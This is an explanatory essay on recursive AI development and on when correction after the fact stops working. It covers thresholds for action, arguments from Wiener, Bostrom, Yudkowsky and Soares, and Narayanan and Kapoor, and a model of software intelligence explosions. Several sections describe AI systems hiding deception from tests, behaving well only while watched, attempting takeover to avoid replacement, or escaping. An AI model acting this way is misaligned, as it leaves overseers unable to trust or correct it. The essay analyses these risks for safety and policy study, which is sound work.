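# Recursive AI development: setting thresholds before correction becomes impossible

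## What recursive AI development is and what makes a step irreversible

In recursive AI development, current AI systems do part of the work of building the next ones, with people still involved. OpenAI and Anthropic already work this way. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human direction. Neither company claims to have achieved this. A generation is one round of the process, from a working model to the successor it helped to build.

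A recursive function takes its own output as its next input. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain compares it to tracing a family tree, where you ask who someone's parents are, then ask the same about the parents, and so on. Mint reported in September 2026 that some companies count any AI contribution to improving a model as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

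The worry about recursive AI development is that faults can pass from one generation of models to the next. Researchers are mostly concerned with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. If such faults could build up until nobody could correct them, rules triggered only by visible harm would come too late.

The idea of recursive AI development is older than any machine that could carry it out. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, a result he called an intelligence explosion. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, name John von Neumann as a forerunner. He argued in the late 1940s that machines below a certain complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make more complex ones. Eliezer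 Yudkowsky later narrowed the idea to systems that improve their own capacity to improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized it as the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change helps. Language models have since made the idea partly practical, but Zhang and colleagues report that most loops in which a model improves itself unaided stall quickly, and that the better ones rely on tests that people designed.

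### From research idea to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Work on one starts with research ideas, such as a new training method, a new source of data, or a change to the model's internal design. Engineers turn these ideas into code and test them on small models, because full-sized training runs are too expensive to spend on ideas that may fail. Ideas that work go into the main training run, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it. Staff then test how capable and how dangerous the model is. Employees often use it before the company releases it to customers.

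AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other stage of AI development. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

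Anthropic tests each new Claude model on experimental work by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A more open-ended trial gave AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) an unsolved problem in safety research: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the poor result and the ideal one. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

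Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a smaller case. Andrej Karpathy, who was working independently at the time and has since joined Anthropic, spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours, then handed the job to an agent. A week later, the agent had cut it to one hour and 39 minutes. Karpathy found none of the agent's changes particularly novel, but he had missed them.

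Much of the work during training is fixing faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting, which would normally take two or three days. Testing has started to change too, with an automated reviewer now reading proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Some of the evidence for Claude's progress is also circular, because a Claude model decides whether a Claude coding session counts as a success.

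Internal use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a new model can start work on its successor before being released to the public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

People still have the most control over deciding what to do. OpenAI's staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system; high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Anthropic has tried to measure how its models' judgement compares with that of researchers. The models are getting better at correcting researchers' mistakes but remain well behind researchers who are making good decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked its models for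 a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, rising to 64% for the best April 2026 model. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

People disagree about how significant this is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's essay a "bait and switch" because, according to Tom's Hardware, he thought it showed faster coding under human direction and no system improving itself. He is right that the essay doesn't show full recursive self-improvement, but faster coding of this kind is still recursive AI development. Anthropic would reply that most progress in the field comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. The published figures can't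 settle the disagreement, because Anthropic has not separated the gains due to AI labour from those due to more chips, more data and human research.

### Assisting, leading and working alone

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides the scale that companies have begun to use. It divides AI research and development into six kinds of work (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and divides those into more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

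Suppose a team wants to know whether a new setting makes training faster. At level 2, where AI "assists", a researcher designs the experiment, writes most of it and asks a model to speed up parts of the job. At level 3, "collaborates", the model does large parts of the work, while the researcher makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At level 4, "leads", the researcher asks for an answer, and the model writes the code, runs the trials and reports the results for approval. At level 5, the researcher has little or nothing left to do.

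Level 5 on one task is a long way from full recursive self-improvement, which requires every task in the chain to reach Level 5. Some tasks may not reach that level for a while. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. Epoch AI adds that future systems might make progress by routes unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

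Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, including the 26% that Claude led, so nearly two-thirds was collaboration under close direction. None of it had reached level 5. These are Anthropic's own ratings, drawn from Slack messages and other internal records, on a scale its designers call "quite subjective". The 26% is also a share of work, not of progress, because a model could lead a quarter of the tasks and add little speed if the remaining tasks held up the rest.

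The same month, OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern needs a fair amount of supervision. OpenAI found that when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

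Current practice is between collaboration and supervised leadership, and it is moving up the scale quickly, at least at the one company that has published a trend. That alone could matter, because AI research might speed up substantially well before it is fully automated. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faulted Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in a risk report.

### Three grades of irreversibility

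Developers and governments mostly rely on post-hoc correction, which means fixing faults after they appear. They can retrain or withdraw the model, or use penalties and new rules. A step is irreversible when this kind of correction no longer works, which can happen in three ways.

Some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can bring back the dead, and once a developer has published a model's weights and strangers have copied them, the developer cannot recall every copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the extreme cases: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. It distinguishes these from disasters, however severe, that leave people able to recover. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster does not by itself show that it could cause a permanent one, but arguments about AI risk often move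 from the first claim to the second.

People could undo other harms, but only by accepting prohibitive losses. If hospitals, banks and power companies had rebuilt their work around a model that turned out to have a hidden fault, withdrawing it would take a single decision but might do more damage than the fault. Zittrain suggested to the Harvard Gazette that mechanisms for reversing course might exist, but people might be unwilling to give up what a cheap superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) had brought them. Whether losses are prohibitive is a matter of judgement, and losses that no government would accept this year could look modest after a catastrophe.

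Correction can also be possible and affordable but arrive too late. Suppose a developer needs three months to find a fault, agree on a remedy and retrain the model, but the fault spreads into the successor in six weeks. The remedy would still work on the original model, but that model would no longer matter, and the successor would already have the fault. The response lag is the time from the first sign of trouble to an effective remedy, and it consists of detecting, deciding and acting.

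A harm can become harder to reverse while people deliberate. If a stolen copy of a model's weights is on one known server, police can seize it. If the weights have spread to a thousand servers in forty countries a week later, nobody can retrieve every copy.

### The point of no return and the trigger

A harm passes the point of no return when it can no longer be corrected, whether or not anyone notices. A trigger is a measurable threshold that a developer or government chooses in advance and at which it must act. Treating the two as the same thing causes much confusion.

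Suppose a village lies below a dam that will break when the water reaches 50 metres, and nobody can stop the flood after that. The water is rising by half a metre an hour, and the villagers need six hours to receive the warning and leave. The mayor therefore has to give the order by 47 metres. At 48 metres the dam would still be intact, but the order would come two hours too late. Because the gauge may be wrong and the rain may get heavier, she sets her red line at 45 metres. This gives her a safety margin of five metres, three for the response lag and two for error. In some years the water will stop rising at 46 metres, and the evacuation will turn out to have been unnecessary.

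The mayor can repaint the line whenever she likes. She cannot repaint the level at which the wall breaks.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may still leave a margin of safety. Each kind of harm may have its own point of no return, and some harms may have none.

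Full recursive self-improvement is not irreversible by definition, although some pessimists treat its start as the moment when humanity gives up control of its future. A company might run such a loop on isolated machines and switch it off. Stolen weights could make a harm impossible to correct even while people still directed every research project.

Proposals for triggers already exist. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants policymakers to name the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, beyond which companies would have reason to move resources to other work. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause has to specify what sets it off, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anyone who has to set such a line, or to judge one that others have set, needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

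1. Will correction after the fact do the job? If faults show themselves early and remedies work, nobody needs a line in advance.
2. How fast is AI development moving, compared with the people and institutions that would have to correct it?
3. Which changes can people undo, at what price and for how long?
4. What should the trigger measure, given that nobody can measure the point of no return directly?
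5. How far ahead of the estimated point of no return should it lie?
6. How will anyone know that a developer has reached it, when the developer holds most of the evidence?
7. What has to happen then, who can compel it, and what would allow work to resume?

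## The argument that correction afterwards is not enough

A trigger is unnecessary if ordinary correction is enough. Most safety rules follow accidents, after investigators work out what went wrong and a government or company changes the rules. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. Regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Some traders lost money, but the markets and the authorities that wrote the new rules survived.

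The argument against relying on this method for recursive AI development has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary regulation learns from failures, so it needs people who can still act after a failure has happened.
2. Some failures remove the means of correcting them.
3. Recursive AI development can produce failures of that kind.
4. For those failures, therefore, people have to act first.

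Premise 2 covers only failures after which nobody can stop the harm from continuing or prevent another failure. A fatal car crash is irreversible, but the premise does not cover it, because engineers can still redesign the car and governments can still ban it.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that acting first is possible and does less harm than it prevents. Someone could accept all three premises and still think that every available precaution would make things worse.

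### How the argument developed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people built it. His argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer. People may eventually understand everything a machine does, he wrote, but perhaps only long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer matters. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react.

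An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his legs. The operator may likewise have full power to stop the machine but not know that he should. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

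The factory is a mild case, since someone else can buy it. Wiener's other example was nuclear war. He thought that learning machines might well be used to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and saw that they could not learn this from experience, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

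The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this point in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because those disasters happened many times and left survivors. With existential risks, Bostrom argued, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable. He argued that people need the foresight to spot new threats and the willingness to accept the moral and economic sacrifices that prevention requires.

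Bostrom accepted that this policy would sometimes guard against dangers that do not exist. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still considered the test to have been an existential risk, because people can only act on what they know when they decide.

Part of Bostrom's claim is true by definition, because nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, or none with any power to act. Whether AI could cause such a disaster is a separate question, which the 2002 paper discusses briefly, as one danger among many.

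Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), apply this argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into the period before any AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and the period after. It argues that developers have to align an AI with their intentions in the first period, and that the alignment has to last into the second. Because testing is safe only in the first period, developers can't thoroughly test their methods under the conditions of the second. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

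Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem by supposing that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. You could try him out as the mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up, so even if he behaved well, you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

Researchers could trick an AI into believing that it can seize power, then train it not to, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled. They add that being told you have a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. Researchers could also try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but they would then depend on a theory of its mind that nobody had tested in that situation.

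Recursive AI development makes correction afterwards harder. If an AI builds a smarter successor, the successor is likely to work differently inside from the model that people studied. Applying the old lessons to the new model therefore requires a theory of how such minds change from one generation to the next, as well as a theory of the first mind.

A little-known preprint, *Beyond Remediation*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI harms in general. Its cases are misinformation, AI-generated defamation and job losses from automation, not recursive AI development. It proposes a "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline", a line beyond which regulators should add preventive safeguards to their usual remedies. A harm crosses the line when nobody can restore what it damaged, it undermines trust across many decisions and institutions, and it spreads faster than any central authority can contain it.

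The preprint's definition of irreversibility is useful because it includes a deadline. A harm counts as effectively irreversible if people cannot restore the affected system to "functional equivalence", so that it works as well as before, within a period that matters for governance. Damage that takes a city eighty years to recover from would count. The Baseline also leaves the handling of most harms unchanged. Regulators would handle repairable product failures in the usual way, apply strict liability (which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless) to local irreversible harms, and reserve design rules for harms that are both irreversible and widespread. Job losses would go to economic policy, because they result from automation working as intended. The preprint presents all this as an addition to existing law, so it does not support abandoning after-the-fact correction.

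### Why more enforcement might not help

The claim about recursive AI development is that correction after the fact fails structurally, meaning that it would fail even with unlimited money, honest officials and companies that wanted to cooperate. This is a stronger claim than the common complaint that enforcement is weak, which usually has an ordinary remedy. If a regulator has ten inspectors for ten thousand factories, for example, it can hire more.

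Correction afterwards is enough if it arrives in time, it works, and someone is able to apply it. Anyone who claims that it must fail therefore has to show that change happens too fast to correct, that faults persist after correction, or that people lose the ability to make corrections.

Correction works only if the response lag, *L*, is shorter than *W*, the time from the first sign of trouble to the point of no return. More staff and better monitoring can shorten *L*, so a long lag is a structural problem only when even the shortest achievable lag is longer than *W*. For example, if stolen weights reached servers in a dozen countries within an hour, and the fastest court in the world needed a day to issue an order, doubling the court's budget would not help. *W* can even be negative, if the first visible sign comes after the point of no return.

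This is Wiener's condition, and it depends heavily on technology. If AI tools let investigators find a fault in minutes, a delay that had looked impossible to shorten would shrink. But the same tools might also speed up the development those investigators are trying to follow.

**Faults can survive correction** even when people have enough time to attempt it. A developer might retrain a model that deceives its users and conclude that the deception has stopped, when the model has only learned to hide it from the tests. Repeating the process might not help, because the tests would still miss the deception. A fault might also escape correction by passing to a successor through data or code that the faulty model produced.

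**People lose the power to correct the system.** They may be dead, unable to reach the system, or unable to take back the authority they have handed over. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the last of these in three stages: people transfer important decisions to AI, their own ability to act weakens, and finally they have no realistic way to restore it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't cause this. A government that lets AI run its tax office loses little of its power to correct the system if it keeps the right to overrule it and staff who know how to replace it.

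A remedy that people could apply but won't because of the consequences doesn't fit this condition neatly. If a government won't switch off a harmful system because the economy depends on it, a more determined government still could. That is a failure of will, even if it is predictable, and it shouldn't count as a loss of power in the structural argument until nobody can switch the system off.

One condition is enough to make correction afterwards inadequate for a given failure, provided that the failure is serious. Most software contains a few faults that survive every attempt to fix them, but people don't call for a halt to software development because of them.

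### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject premise 3. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly enough for people to adapt. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

They distinguish inventing an AI method from using it. A laboratory can invent a method overnight, but companies still have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before those products make much difference. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station opened, because they had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and reorganise production.

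Dangerous uses tend to spread even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways their makers don't foresee. The healthcare software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. People found the fault because the tool failed in public, in a setting where doctors could ignore it.

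Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer the worry about misaligned AI. They argue that a system has to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gives it important powers. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. A system that badly misreads its instructions would therefore fail long before it could do much damage. They accept that some leading models have already behaved deceptively, but regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

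They think the risks come mainly from deployment, so how fast laboratories improve their methods is not directly relevant. They expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives, but say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want some action before harm occurs. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when it does. Examples include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger computer security. The two sides disagree about whether governments should restrict AI development or prepare everyone else for its failures.

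They think restrictions could make AI more dangerous. If a few licensed companies supplied the models everyone else relied on, one flaw could affect every user at once, much as computer worms spread through copies of Windows worldwide in the 2000s. They also argue that rules based on a feared catastrophe limit people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people reject, and that the probabilities behind these rules are little more than personal judgements.

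Kapoor and Narayanan developed this objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon, restricting its export and opening a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and people brought them under control with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws, without having to restrict access to computers. Since rivals can match the best AI models within months, Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would gain little time and would have to become steadily harsher to keep working.

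This argument is strong against many proposals for regulating AI products but weaker against premise 3, because recursive AI development takes place largely inside the companies that build the models. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use a new model on its own code the same day. It has no outside customer to persuade, and it decides for itself how much testing is enough. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its research that Claude leads rose steeply within six months, much faster than the electric motor was adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a model inside a laboratory cannot do much harm until it gains access to the outside world. That is true of many harms, but they point out in their own follow-up essay that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A model that escaped, or thieves who stole its weights,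 could skip it too.

Their example of self-driving cars shows that the speed of improvement depends heavily on the setting. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of trial and improvement for over two decades, because each mistake could kill someone. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaZero, as evidence of how quickly a system can surpass human knowledge. AI research resembles both cases, since agents can run small experiments quickly, cheaply and without endangering anyone, but full-sized training runs are slow and expensive. Nobody knows yet whether the small experiments or the full-sized runs will determine how fast the research advances.

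The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also objects that, although the effects of AI may well be gradual at first, it doesn't follow that they will stay gradual or that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. It nevertheless says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, since a country facing an abnormal technology shouldn't slow down its own defences.

The screening argument also has a gap. A robot that steals paperclips is easy to catch because it misbehaves openly. Screening works less well on a system that behaves properly in minor jobs because it is being watched, as the story about Bob illustrates. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detection will improve along with deception. It may, but this is only an expectation. If they are wrong, faults could survive correction without anyone noticing.

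Resilience also requires that something be left to recover, so Bostrom would say that it suits every disaster except the existential catastrophes he was writing about. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider a company so large that its failure might destroy civilisation, and agree that its later bankruptcy would be little consolation. They propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful, which has to be done before the failure occurs.

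They concede that safety regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too fast for regulators to intervene in time. In 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they proposed watching the adoption rate closely. They have also become less satisfied with society's preparations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same theme, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay calls the American government's resilience efforts underwhelming and says that attempts to make AI safer through ordinary policy have yet to produce concrete federal action. Because these defences have not been built, they cannot replace a threshold.

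The engineering methods they themselves recommend for controlling AI include circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it passes a predefined safety limit. A trigger for recursive AI development would apply the same idea to a company's research programme. They would probably object to its scale and to letting a government choose the limit, but not to choosing a limit in advance.

### Whether lessons carry over

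Another reply challenges Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument. AI has mostly improved gradually, so the last model that cannot overpower humanity will probably be much like the first one that can. Developers will have studied the earlier model for months, with a chance to see it lie or hide its abilities if it does so. The methods that worked on it will probably also work on a model that is only slightly better. On this view, the change from "Before" to "After" is small, and people will have a great deal of relevant experience when they make it.

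Failed attempts by AIs to seize power could add to that experience. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of success might try anyway because it expects more capable AIs to replace it. People would probably defeat it and would then have a very clear warning.

The speed at which AI becomes superintelligent also matters. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* thinks that if people had three years to work with AIs of roughly human ability before the systems became obviously superintelligent, the case would be much harder to analyse and an AI takeover would be about three times less likely. People could use those years to study the systems and put them to work on safety problems, as Anthropic has begun to do. The estimate is one person's judgement, but it shows that someone can accept the basic danger and still think the risk depends heavily on speed.

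*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly treats an AI takeover as plausible but rejects the claim, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that one is more than 98% likely. Its author also worries that such confidence has made the whole subject less credible. A person can reject near-certainty and still want a threshold, since few people would board an aircraft with even a 10% chance of crashing.

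Defenders of the argument answer that two AIs can have nearly the same abilities and very different opportunities. A bank clerk is the same person before and after the security cameras break, but afterwards he can steal more easily. If he never stole while the cameras worked, his employer has learned something about him, but still doesn't know whether he would steal without them, which is what it most needs to know. A commenter discussing *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies this to warning shots. An AI that gambles on a 10% chance of taking over may well give people a warning, but one that can take over with at least 95% confidence is still in a new situation, where its behaviour hasn't been tested.

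It isn't obvious that there will be a "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the first point, "if there is one", at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, which is roughly the ability to take control whatever people do. That point may never come if power stays spread among many people, companies and competing AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring. They note that a scheme in which several superintelligences police each other would also have to work the first time.

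Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the disagreement with an analogy from physics. Aliens promise humanity great wealth if it delivers a package to another star, and destruction if it fails. Scientists who know only Newton's laws want to launch, because those laws have made an enormous number of successful predictions. But the laws break down near the speed of light, and the only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator would have the nerve, or the understanding, to refuse permission on that evidence. This doubt is part of why they want the world to stop pursuing superintelligence altogether, and it is a serious challenge to anyone who hopes to manage the danger with a threshold.

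The analogy can also support their critics. Newton's laws fail gradually. At 1% of the speed of light, a moving clock runs slow by about one part in 20,000, and at 90% it runs slow by more than half. Engineers who sped up their ships a little at a time would see the error growing and could correct their theory long before a delivery went badly wrong. They would be in trouble only if they jumped from slow ships to fast ones, or if the error stayed at zero and then appeared suddenly.

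The dispute therefore depends on two things that people can study. The first is how large the steps between generations are relative to the time people have to learn from each one. Fast recursive development would make the steps larger or the time shorter. The second is whether a model's behaviour changes gradually as its opportunities grow or suddenly when it recognises a real chance. Developers can partly test this by giving models small but real powers and watching how they use them. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no such test reproduces the final case, but imperfect tests can still be informative. If models misused modest powers more often as the powers grew, that would be a good reason not to grant larger ones. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence, because an AI waiting for a better chance would also behave well.

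### What follows if the premises hold

If all the premises are true, correction afterwards is not enough for certain failures of recursive AI development, and some protection has to be in place before they occur. The argument leaves open what that protection should be. A limit on development would satisfy the conclusion, as would a ban or Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures, if those measures were strong enough. The argument also doesn't establish how likely disaster is, since premise 3 is only that recursive development *can* produce such failures. A government that wants to justify an expensive rule needs to know roughly how likely they are.

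Premise 1 is a historical claim that few people dispute, although some industries, such as nuclear power, have also relied on safety rules written in advance. Premise 2 needs little evidence, because human extinction would remove the means of correction. Almost all the serious disagreement is about premise 3, which is empirical. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step, from the initial failure to the loss of any way to recover. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

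The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence for either side, because people who think AI is a normal technology and people who think the first unmistakable failure will be irreversible both expect calm at this stage. But the three conditions can be checked without waiting for a catastrophe. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether retraining removes it. Auditors can find out who is able to shut a system down and whether they have ever practised doing so. Speed is the easiest to start with, because AI companies publish the release dates of their models, and courts and regulators record how long they take to act.

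## Comparing the speed of AI development with the speed of correction

Correction comes too late when a harm becomes irreversible before people have finished responding to it. Nobody knows how quickly recursive AI development could cause such a harm, because nobody has seen the process run by itself. But economists have estimated how fast it might go, and two incidents in 2026 show how long people can take to respond when something goes wrong.

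### A model of AI doing its own research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Every improvement would then have to come from software, in which they include algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. They say software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research.

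Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software has doubled, and the chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs will need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they will need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

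The model reduces this contest to one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. One doubling of software therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of total effort, so each new doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

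times as long as the last. At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. Below 1, progress fizzles. Above 1, it accelerates, and Eth and Davidson call the result a software intelligence explosion.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The formula gives these times, in months:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Change each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
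| 0.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 13.1 | about 35% longer |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | about 11% shorter |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | about 29% shorter |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. At *r* = 2, that period is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 14 months, after which growth in the model is unbounded. At *r* = 1.2, the period is about three years.

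The four-month start is only an assumption. Eth and Davidson's own example starts with a doubling in one month, because a large automated workforce would probably speed up research at once. Even at *r* = 0.7, software would then improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly how fast the best AI systems improve today with extra chips. A fizzle can therefore be fast for a while, and it would start from systems that could already automate AI research. The follow-up study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the initial speed-up in more detail, along with the distance to the limits of software.

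### Why real growth would not become infinite

No real process reaches infinity after 14 months. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to travel through the chips. As software approaches those limits, *r* has to fall, and it reaches zero at the limit, where further research can't improve the software.

This doesn't establish whether growth would stop soon enough to be safe. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above human ability. They also point out that developers already train their largest models with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Growth can't become infinite as the curve does, but it may still become very fast.

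The time needed to build each new system is another obstacle to explosive growth. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot become infinite unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. He also describes a neglected middle case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. That might still be too fast for a regulator to keep up with.

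Training the most capable models can occupy large data centres for months, but Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could get shorter as algorithms improve. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But a developer that uses efficiency gains to shorten training has less left over for making the model more capable, and it may not be able to do both fast enough. Davidson estimates that, with retraining, getting from full automation to strongly superhuman AI would take between one and three times as long as it would without retraining.

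The time between model generations also affects how carefully developers can check for problems. A developer can inspect a new model before letting it work on the next one, and six months between generations leaves some time for a careful inspection. If competition or automation cuts that to two weeks, the inspection must either become much faster or delay development.

### What the evidence says about *r*

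Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and got a median *r* of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

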